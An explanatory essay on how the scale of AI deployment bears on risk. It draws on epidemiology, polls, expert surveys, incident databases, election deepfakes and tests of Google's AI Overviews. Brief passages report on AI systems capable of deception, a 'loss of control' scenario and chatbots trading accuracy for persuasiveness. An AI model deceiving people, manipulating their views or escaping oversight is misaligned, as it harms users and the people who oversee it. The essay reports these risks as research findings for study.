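# Should the public fear widely deployed AI systems? How far the scale of deployment justifies concern

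## How a small risk becomes a large harm when many people use a system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that answer questions, write text, make pictures, drive cars or sort job applications, mostly by applying patterns learned from large amounts of data. More than a billion people now use them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the weekly users of the leading systems at 700 million or more at the start of the year, and notes that people took up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, and more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers to it. According to the report, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

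When a very large number of people use a system, a fault that affects only a tiny share of them can still harm many people. Whether this justifies fear depends on the kind of fault and on whether a government or a single user is asking. Epidemiologists and safety engineers worked out most of this reasoning long before chatbots existed.

*Deployment scale* means how many people use a system or feel its effects, how often, and in how many parts of their lives. A system with fewer users can have a broader range of uses. Suppose 500 million people use a translation app on holiday, while 50 million consult a chatbot about their health, debts and marriages. The app has ten times as many users, but a consistent bias in the chatbot's advice would affect the same person repeatedly, in several parts of their life. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper,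 argues that a general-purpose assistant can connect advice on topics that people used to take to separate services or relationships. Scale also includes people who are affected by a system but never use it, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car.

### The basic calculation

Safety engineers treat risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. The international standard for risk management, ISO 31000, advises organisations to rank risks that way and to spend effort in proportion to expected harm, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, explain. For a system with many users the likelihood breaks down into several parts:

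**excess harm = (users × uses per user × failure rate × share of failures that hurt someone × severity) − baseline**

The *failure rate* is the share of uses in which the system does something wrong, whether or not that hurts anyone. The *baseline* is how much of the same harm would occur without the AI system. Subtracting the baseline from the total harm gives the *excess harm*, the part the system is responsible for.

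Suppose 100 million people each use a chatbot ten times a week, the chatbot fails once in every 100,000 uses, and one failure in a hundred hurts somebody. In a week, there would be a billion uses, 10,000 failures and 100 people hurt, and each user's risk that week would be one in a million. In the table, only the number of users changes.

| Users (invented) | Failures per week | People hurt per week | Risk to one user per week |
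|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 | 1 in a million |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 in a million |

Whether a chatbot increases harm overall depends on how many injuries would have happened without it. Suppose 100 of its 100 million users take a wrong dose of medicine each week because of its advice. If the same people would have made 80 such mistakes by relying on search engines, leaflets and relatives, the chatbot adds 20 injuries a week. If they would have made 130, it prevents 30, although 100 people a week could still trace their injury to the chatbot, while those it protected would not know they had avoided one.

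The factors multiply, so a tenfold error in any of them makes the answer wrong tenfold, and the failure rate is usually a guess from laboratory tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 standard safety tests and found that 79% rely mainly or only on a pass-or-fail proportion. Only 36 of the tests separate mild harms from grave ones. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of bad requests that a model fails to refuse by how often real users make such requests. They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful or toxic content. These scores are similar, but hateful requests were almost three times as common in a large collection of real conversations. The estimated exposure was about 7 in 100,000 queries for hateful content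 and 1 in 100,000 for self-harm. Neither figure measures how many people were harmed, and Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score may not halve the injury it represents.

### Public concern and personal fear

In the table, the third column grows with the number of users, while the last column stays the same. Whenever failures are *independent*, meaning that a failure for one user makes a failure for another no more likely, more users raise the total harm without raising any one person's risk. Scale can therefore justify public concern without justifying personal fear. A regulator has good reason to act on the invented chatbot's 5,200 injuries a year, but a user deciding whether to open it faces a risk of about one in 19,000 over the same year and may reasonably not care.

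In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) distinguished the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's rate of disease. He based two prevention strategies on this distinction, one for people at high risk and one for everybody. A large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk, according to the summary of Rose's point in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*. A preventive measure can therefore do a great deal for the population but almost nothing that any one participant would notice, which Rose called the prevention paradox. If the same holds for AI, users will not press a company very hard to remove a one-in-a-million fault, so someone else will have to.

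Neither the average risk nor the total number of users shows how the risk is distributed. Suppose all 100 weekly injuries in the example fall on the 1% of users who come to the chatbot in some kind of crisis. Their risk is then one in 10,000 a week, or roughly one in 190 over a year, and the other 99 million users face no risk. It would be sensible for the one million users in crisis to fear for their own safety.

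Failures can also be *correlated*, meaning that many copies or users of a system fail at the same time for the same reason, as when Waymo's driverless taxis stalled across San Francisco during a power cut. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that deployments that share a model, data or infrastructure may also share its weaknesses, so a single flaw can reach many applications at once. Expected harm does not reflect whether injuries happen all at once or are spread over time. A country's hospitals can treat a hundred injuries every week without much trouble but would struggle badly with 5,200 on one day a year, even though the yearly average is the same.

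### The objection that benefits multiply too

Wider use multiplies benefits as well as harms. If a chatbot helps 99,999 people for each one it fails, doubling its users doubles both the help and the failures, so the ratio stays the same. By this reasoning, a tool worth having for a thousand people would be worth having for a billion, and the number of users would be no argument against it. People who write about the dangers mostly accept that scale also increases benefits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that cheap copying widens access to useful services, and *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* acknowledges that repetition can strengthen learning and provide useful support.

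The objection is correct in many cases. A larger user base increases both total harm and total benefit, but it gives no further reason for fear when failures are independent, victims can recover, the harm shows up quickly, and the people at risk chose the system for its advantages. The replies to the objection concern cases where one of those conditions is missing.

Correlated failure is the simplest way a small risk becomes a large harm. A system's benefits tend to come in small amounts every day, but a shared fault can harm many users at once, when they have no substitute ready.

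Irreversible harm is hard to weigh against small benefits to many people. Saving a million people ten minutes each is a real gain, but most people would hesitate to say it makes up for a death, which no later correction can undo. Rapid release makes this problem worse, because a company that gives a new version to 100 million people in a week loses the chance to find its faults while only a few thousand people are using it.

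Some harms build up slowly. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* uses the term *accumulative AI risk* for danger that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of a person's exchanges with AI. A thousand conversations, each harmless on its own, might together shift someone's beliefs or leave them dependent on AI. The calculation above cannot represent this because it treats each use as independent. Scale also makes such harm harder to detect. Rose pointed out that when everyone in a population has the same exposure, comparing the sick with the healthy cannot reveal the cause and shows only who was more susceptible. AI use is still uneven enough to compare users with non-users, though there are fewer non-users each year in the countries where AI is most common. Bengio and colleagues use the term *systemic risks* only for risks that result from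 widespread deployment across society and the economy, including effects on jobs and human autonomy.

Finally, the benefits and the harms may go to different people. An employer who screens applicants with software saves money, and the rejected applicant gets none of it. Adding up the gains and losses shows whether society comes out ahead, but it doesn't justify the loss to a person who never agreed to take part.

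### Scale in *Weapons of Math Destruction*

That last complaint is central to *Weapons of Math Destruction* (O'Neil, 2016), the book that made scale a standard criticism of algorithms. O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, wrote about statistical models that score people, well before today's chatbots. She said harmful models share three features: opacity (the people judged cannot see how the model works), scale and damage.

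O'Neil's opening case is Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in Washington, D.C., with excellent reviews from her principal and from parents. In 2011 the district dismissed her and 205 others for low evaluation scores. Half of Wysocki's score came from a model that estimated how much her pupils had progressed. O'Neil considers the class far too small to support such an estimate. Wysocki suspected that teachers at her pupils' previous school had corrected their tests, which would have made normal results look like a decline. A district official conceded that the erasures on those tests were "suggestive", but the district did not reverse her dismissal.

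O'Neil writes that scale turns such models "from local nuisances into tsunami forces", but she means something closer to breadth of use than to the number of people affected. Her credit score example shows this better than the case of the 206 teachers, who are a small group. If one bank misjudges a borrower, that person loses a loan. Once landlords, employers and car dealers consult the same score, the mistake affects the borrower's dealings with them too, so the risk to each person rises along with the total harm. This is the exception to the rule about independent failures, and it anticipates what researchers now call *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make the same mistakes.

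Her criterion is loose. She admits that a couple of her examples are not yet large and includes them because they could grow, but nearly any piece of software could pass that test. She also addresses the objection that these models have benefits. She agrees that some of them send people to Harvard, find them cheap loans or shorten their sentences, but answers that so many others suffer. As a count of harms, this answer is incomplete because it omits the unfair decisions that school principals, loan officers and judges make without any software. It is more convincing as a point about fairness, because people can at least argue with a principal who misjudges them.

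### Grades of evidence

Fears about AI range from injuries with named victims to events that have never happened, so the same calculation does not deserve equal weight for all of them. It helps to sort these fears by the evidence for them.

A *visible harm* has identified victims or a measured effect. Bengio and colleagues say it is well documented that people use AI for scams, blackmail and making sexual images of others without their consent. They cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had made such images of them. But they find little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

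A harm is *partly visible* when researchers have counted worrying events but have not established how much harm the AI caused. One example from the same report is companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner. Tens of millions of people use these apps, and a small minority of them show signs of growing lonelier and spending less time with others. But lonely people may also be the ones who seek out such apps, so the pattern alone does not show whether the loneliness or the app use came first.

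A *speculative harm* has not occurred, and the case for taking it seriously rests on tests, forecasts or argument. Bengio and colleagues discuss one example, "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Using evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working for long periods without supervision.

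These grades rank harms by the strength of the evidence for them, so a speculative harm may be far larger than any visible one. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma": if policymakers act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave the public unprotected. A harm missing from the report is not necessarily minor, because the 2026 edition focuses only on risks at the frontier of AI capability and drops subjects that the previous one covered, including bias, privacy and copyright.

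### Why incident databases give counts and not rates

Much of the evidence for visible and partly visible harms comes from incident databases. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, whose editors compile cases from the press and from volunteers' submissions, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Their totals have climbed steeply, but this does not by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous, because the databases don't record the number of uses in which the harm could have happened. A total can rise because of any one of three factors that Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) list in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*: how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often each use does harm.

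The number of news reports attached to an incident can depend on one person. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific volunteer often supplies many of them. One such volunteer described stopping when new articles ceased to be interesting, or when time ran out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, cautions that reliance on the media overrepresents large, English-speaking companies. In its data, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Google's parent, Alphabet. That might be because OpenAI's products are dangerous, or only because they have an enormous number of users and the press attention that follows. Incident reports also miss most slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that dependency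 and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event that anyone could report.

Counts from databases can also be too high. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two entries that summarised a wider problem.

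They then estimated the missing denominator, the total number of conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Using figures from OpenAI and assuming that other companies' chatbots behave similarly, they estimated that this total rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of bad responses therefore grew by a factor of 1.7, even though the rate fell from about 60% to 33%.

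The inputs are rough, and the authors' model gives that reading a 59% probability, against 10% for the reading in which use and the rate of bad responses both rose. They count a bad response as harm whether or not it led to an injury, which makes it a failure in the terms used above. Their estimate also has no baseline. They say a full analysis would have to subtract the harm that AI prevents by displacing other causes of harm, but nobody has yet measured that prevented harm for these conversations.

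## What the public fears and what experts expect

Most people learn about AI's dangers from the news, from friends and from using the products, rather than from incident databases. *Risk perception* means how likely and how bad people judge a danger to be. Most polls on AI instead measure people's general mood about it, and the results depend a good deal on how the questions are worded.

### The American mood since 2021

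The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the results from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The latest results are from June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 |
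|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% |

Nearly all of the national rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while ChatGPT was becoming widely known. The number of people using AI has multiplied since then, but the national figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, so concern has not simply followed the scale of deployment. Adults under 30 are the exception, with concern up 13 points since 2023 and a majority more concerned than excited for the first time.

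One pollster's question is weak evidence of what a whole country thinks. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared Pew's result with four other recent surveys. He used only probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random, and left out the many opt-in polls, which use online panels that anyone can join. To show how opt-in polls can mislead, he cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% agreed.

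All five surveys found more negative than positive views, but the gap varied widely. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, and only 9% in each survey chose the positive one. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 34% said more good and 55% said more harm. Much of the difference between 9% and 34% probably comes from people with mixed feelings who choose a middle answer when one is offered. Strong feelings were mostly negative. In an Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

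Roser also points out that Pew worded its question differently in 2021, when it began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Some of the change since then may come from the wording, though the recent rise among young adults is harder to explain that way.

The largest survey of specific fears about AI comes from Anthropic (2026), a company that sells it. The first results of its *Public Record* series cover 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, who looked through a list of 20 possible harms in late 2025. Job loss worried 64% of them, "cognitive dependency" (becoming unable to think without AI) 56%, and misinformation 52%. For each of the other 17 harms, most people said they were not worried. Respondents mentioned crime, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

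The threshold for these percentages was low, because Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". The respondents also came from YouGov's online panel, the kind of sample that Roser excluded. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how the public sees its industry, but the results were unflattering to AI companies. 15% of respondents trusted them to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list.

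The survey also found that about a fifth of people worried about dependency said losing access to AI tomorrow would disrupt their lives significantly, compared with about a third of those who were not worried. Many of the worried respondents may have been thinking of their children or of society, which would make this result unsurprising. Still, asking people about their worries is a poor way to identify who is at risk.

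### Other countries are less worried

American opinion is unusual. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), adds that worry is high in Western countries.

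A 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries seems gloomier than Gallup's. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* found no country in which excitement was the most common answer. Much of the conflict with Gallup may again come from the middle answer, since a median of 42% chose "equally concerned and excited". The differences between countries are more informative than the overall levels of concern. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) put the figure at 19% in India and 16% in South Korea.

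The polling company Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so people can report both. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), 64% of people in the Asia-Pacific countries said AI products made them excited, and 52% said the products made them nervous. In North America, 29% were excited and 65% were nervous. Indians were among the most excited, at 79%, but 63% of them were also nervous, a combination that would count as the middle answer to Pew's question. According to Ipsos figures reported by Malay Mail (2026), 85% of people in China think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, compared with an average of 55% across all the countries, 44% in Western Europe and 38% in the United States.

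People in Seoul and Ohio can use the same chatbots, so failure rates can hardly explain a difference this large. Trust in government is one plausible reason. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of AI statistics, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. Wealth does not explain the pattern well. Concern is more widespread in high-income countries, but South Korea is an exception, and YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found a divide even among rich Western countries.

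### Pew's experts are mostly optimistic

Experts might be a better guide to the danger than the public's mood. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of the two groups' views. It draws on an August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults, taken from a random panel and weighted to match the population, and a survey of 1,013 AI experts conducted between August and October 2024.

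To find the experts, Pew's researchers listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, and wrote to those who lived in the United States. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research. Nobody knows the makeup of the full population of AI experts, so the researchers could not weight the answers to match it, and they say the results represent only the people who replied.

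| Share of each group who say | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| They are more excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| AI is more likely to benefit them personally than harm them | 24% | 76% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI would do better than people who drive for a living | 19% | 51% |
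| They are highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| They are highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| They are highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| They are highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| They worry more about too little regulation than too much | about 60% | 56% |
| They have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

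The public and experts disagree widely about what AI will do for people, but they hold similar views on false information, bias and weak regulation. Only about one in ten people in each group expected AI to be good for elections. Because experts share these concerns, their views don't show that public fear is mistaken. The public was less pessimistic than experts on one question, with 33% expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts.

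The 83% not in that 17% include people who expected equal good and bad effects and people who did not know what to expect. When asked about their own lives, 43% of the public expected harm, 24% expected benefit and 33% were unsure.

Experts disagreed among themselves nearly as much as they disagreed with the public. McClain and colleagues found that 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the female experts. Together with the headline figure, these percentages imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If the panel had included equal numbers of men and women who answered the same way, the headline figure would have been about 50%. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

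### The Delphi panel is alarmed

A year later, another group of experts was much more pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, which collects judgements anonymously over several rounds and lets people revise them after seeing what others said and why. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered between September and November 2025; 214 completed all three rounds. The researchers sought people who knew about "identifying, assessing, or addressing harms" from AI. They recruited through a database, referrals from colleagues, targeted approaches and a public form where anyone could nominate themselves, then screened candidates for experience or publications.

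The experts rated 24 kinds of risk. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms or privacy.

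If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The estimate was highest, at 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons. People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21%, followed by the concentration of power in a few hands at 18%. The estimate for false information was 12.8%. When the experts assumed that governments and companies made sensible, affordable efforts to reduce the risks, their estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and fell below 5% for none.

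When asked to name the three risks that worried them most, the panel members gave varied answers. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, followed by concentrated power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been drawn to risks outside their own field, or that the study's scale missed something they cared about.

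A 10% chance of catastrophe covers much more than a million deaths, because $100 billion of damage also meets the definition. Hurricane Katrina did more than that in 2005, and few people would put it in the same class as a million deaths. Fraud could reach the financial threshold without killing anybody. The researchers set the threshold at $10 billion in a pilot, but had to raise it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. A harm costing $20 billion a year would reach the new threshold in five years if an expert added the years together.

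Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They describe the percentages as summaries of belief that have not been calibrated against real events, and they treat 10% as a convenient reference level. Their experts know about AI risk but have no track record as forecasters, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. For comparison, participants in forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, although they were counting only catastrophes with at least about 800 million deaths.

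A reader also cannot combine the 18 figures into an overall chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask about the risks jointly and catastrophes would probably share causes.

Whether "the experts" are optimistic or alarmed therefore depends on who is surveyed. A sample of conference speakers includes many people who build AI, while a sample of specialists in harm consists of people whose job is to study what could go wrong. The questions also differed. Pew asked about the overall effect on one country over 20 years, while the Delphi study covered the worst outcomes worldwide within five. The same person could consistently be optimistic about the first and pessimistic about the second.

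### Why lay people and experts judge risks differently

Psychologists have studied disagreements of this kind since the 1970s, mostly over nuclear power and chemicals. Paul Slovic summarized the findings in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In one study, members of the League of Women Voters, college students and 15 professional risk assessors ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the professionals ranked it 20th. But the professionals ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them 22nd.

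Lay people gave nuclear power one of the lowest estimates of deaths in an average year, so overestimating the death toll does not explain how they ranked its risk. The professionals' rankings closely followed expected deaths, while the lay rankings depended on other qualities, which Slovic grouped under two headings. *Dread* covers a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The *unknown* covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, or slow to cause harm.

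AI has most of these qualities. It is new, even its makers cannot fully explain how it reaches an answer, and people encounter it in job applications and customer service whether they want to or not. In Pew's paired survey, 55% of the public and 57% of the experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Because the two figures are so close, lack of control cannot account for much of the gap between the two groups.

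In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argued that when a danger stirs strong emotion, people focus on the bad outcome and give little thought to how likely it is. He cited an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), who asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk. The typical answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10, so a chance 99 times as large raised the price by less than half.

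If people react to AI as they did to the shock rather than the $20, they will demand protection from terrible but unlikely dangers and give less attention to dull, common ones. Polls cannot easily show whether this is happening, because most measure how concerned people are without having them estimate a probability. In the Quinnipiac poll on human survival that Roser cites, a respondent who is "very concerned" could think the chance is one in two or one in a thousand.

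Slovic wrote that "there is wisdom as well as error in public attitudes and perceptions", because a count of deaths leaves out things that matter, such as consent and fairness. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that, for the same benefit, people accept risks about 1,000 times as great from activities they choose as from those that others impose. Most people would think it reasonable to hold a driverless car to a stricter safety standard for pedestrians than for its passengers. Someone who objects that a hiring program rejects applicants without giving reasons is raising a concern about fairness, which doesn't depend on a mistaken estimate of risk.

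This reply supports the public's values, but many of the differences in Pew's survey concern facts. Whether AI will reduce the number of jobs, or drive better than a taxi driver, does not depend on consent. Even the worry about catastrophe is only partly sound. People have good reason to mind a thousand deaths in one day more than the same number spread over ten years, as they would with any correlated failure, but treating a one-in-a-million chance of such a day as if it were one in ten is less sensible.

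### What each group stands to gain, and what it knows

Experts' optimism may come partly from self-interest rather than knowledge. Three-quarters of Pew's experts expected AI to benefit them personally, and many already earn their living from it. University and company experts also differ in how much they trust companies, as one would expect if employment shapes opinion, although people who distrust companies may also choose to stay at universities.

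Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found a sharper contrast when they asked whether companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted work without the owner's explicit consent. Of the 76 practitioners surveyed, who research or build AI, 31% were in favour, compared with 4% of the 212 members of the public. Loakman and Lin mention a conflict of interest as one possible reason, since practitioners who can build products faster may earn more, but 64% of the practitioners opposed the practice. The percentages are rough because the respondents were mostly Europeans recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site.

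Specialists in AI risk have interests too, since their grants, jobs and invitations depend on AI being dangerous enough to study. That is no more reason to dismiss the Delphi panel than a salary is to dismiss an engineer, but the interests of the two groups of experts push them in opposite directions.

The public judges AI with limited information. A third of Pew's lay respondents could not say whether AI would help or harm them, and between 13% and 26% were unsure about its effect on any given occupation. Greater familiarity does not always reduce fear. Most American adults under 30 use chatbots, yet concern has grown fastest in this group. In Anthropic's survey, 46% of those who used AI daily at work worried about dependency, compared with 62% of those who never used it at work. But people who like a technology tend to use it more, and Anthropic attributes the calm of the heaviest users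 partly to the outlook of early adopters.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Most of these fears concern outcomes that are years away, but the fear that people would use AI to spread false information during the 2024 elections could be checked against events that year. Part of this fear was about *deepfakes*, which are realistic videos, images or recordings, made with AI, of things real people never did or said. In January 2024, at the start of a year in which billions of people could vote, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts. That September, Pew found that 57% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to spread false information about the presidential election. Lay people and experts shared this concern.

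The year began as they feared, with phone calls in January that imitated President Biden's voice and told thousands of Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had commissioned the calls, and the US telecommunications regulator fined him $6 million.

Researchers who reviewed the year found far less of this than forecasts had suggested. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. It found no sign that they had changed a result, but it did find that they confused voters about what was real. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the year's major elections, though it had an interest in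 reporting a low number.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined what deepfakes added to the deception already possible without AI. Half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that someone could have made content similar to the deceptive half cheaply without AI, by editing a photograph or hiring an impersonator. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an American charity, in which "cheap fakes" made with ordinary tools outnumbered AI fakes by about seven to one. On this view, deepfakes added little harm, because misinformation was limited less by the cost of making it than by how many people wanted to believe it.

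These reviews could count only the fakes that somebody noticed. They would miss clips shared privately between friends and forgeries good enough to pass as real. They also contain little about politicians dismissing genuine evidence as fake, as Donald Trump did in August 2024 when he falsely claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally. Still, the predicted flood of fakes would have been hard to miss, and it did not come in 2024.

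Experiments since then suggest that the concern may have been about the wrong product. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with chatbots. The chatbots changed opinions, mostly by making many factual claims, and methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, ran a similar test before the 2024 US election. A chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points.

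The participants had agreed to a political conversation, which most voters avoid, so a campaign would struggle to repeat these results. But a chatbot that people already consult has an audience. If the answers of one with hundreds of millions of users slightly favoured a candidate, they would push all those users in the same direction at once, and fact-checkers would have no single fake to expose. Nobody has shown that this has happened, so the harm remains speculative, though there is good experimental evidence for one of its steps.

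The campaign for the 2026 US midterms brought deepfakes into official advertising. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns, released a deepfake video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. In it, the fake Schumer spoke words the real Schumer had said in an interview with a news outlet, and a small label disclosed the use of AI. The advert shows that a major party was willing to use deepfakes openly, but not that doing so won any votes.

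The public feared AI's effect on politics before there was evidence of one. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reported that AI "harming the political process" ranked third among Americans' fears in a Chapman University survey from the spring of 2026, behind corrupt officials and another world war. That phrase could cover slanted chatbots and false denials as well as fake videos, so a low count of deepfakes would address only part of the fear.

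## Wrong answers in Google's AI Overviews

False information from AI was one of the few dangers that worried Pew's experts at least as much as the public. Most people who get information from AI did not have to seek it out. Since 2024 Google has placed short answers, called AI Overviews, at the top of many of its results pages. Google's AI model, Gemini, writes each answer using web pages that the search engine finds, and usually links to some of them. More than 2.5 billion people a month use Overviews, according to a Google figure in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) points out that many users may not realise a machine wrote the answer.

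### The Oumi analysis

Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, ran the best-known test of these answers at the request of The New York Times. The Times published the results in April 2026, in an article that also appeared in The Star as *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI created to test AI models. It ran them in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. A separate AI model compared each Overview with the known answer. The share of correct Overviews rose from 85% in October to 91% in February.

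Some Overviews were wrong even though Google had found the right page. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's list of members, which includes him, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the correct answers. In October, 37% of correct answers contained something the links did not fully support, and by February this rose to 56%. Of all the February Overviews, 39% were both correct and fully supported. This is a strict test, because an Overview that gives the right date still fails if one extra sentence lacks support. Oumi compared Overviews only with the passages Google's links pointed to, and it checked its AI judges by hand on small samples, one of just 25 Overviews.

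Xu and colleagues checked Overviews against the full text of the linked pages. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims. About 11% of the claims failed this check, compared with a third in Oumi's analysis. Most of the failed claims did not appear on any linked page, but a linked page contradicted 2.7% of all claims. The researchers could not read linked social media pages. If those pages supported every failed claim in the Overviews that cited them, the failure rate would fall to about 5%.

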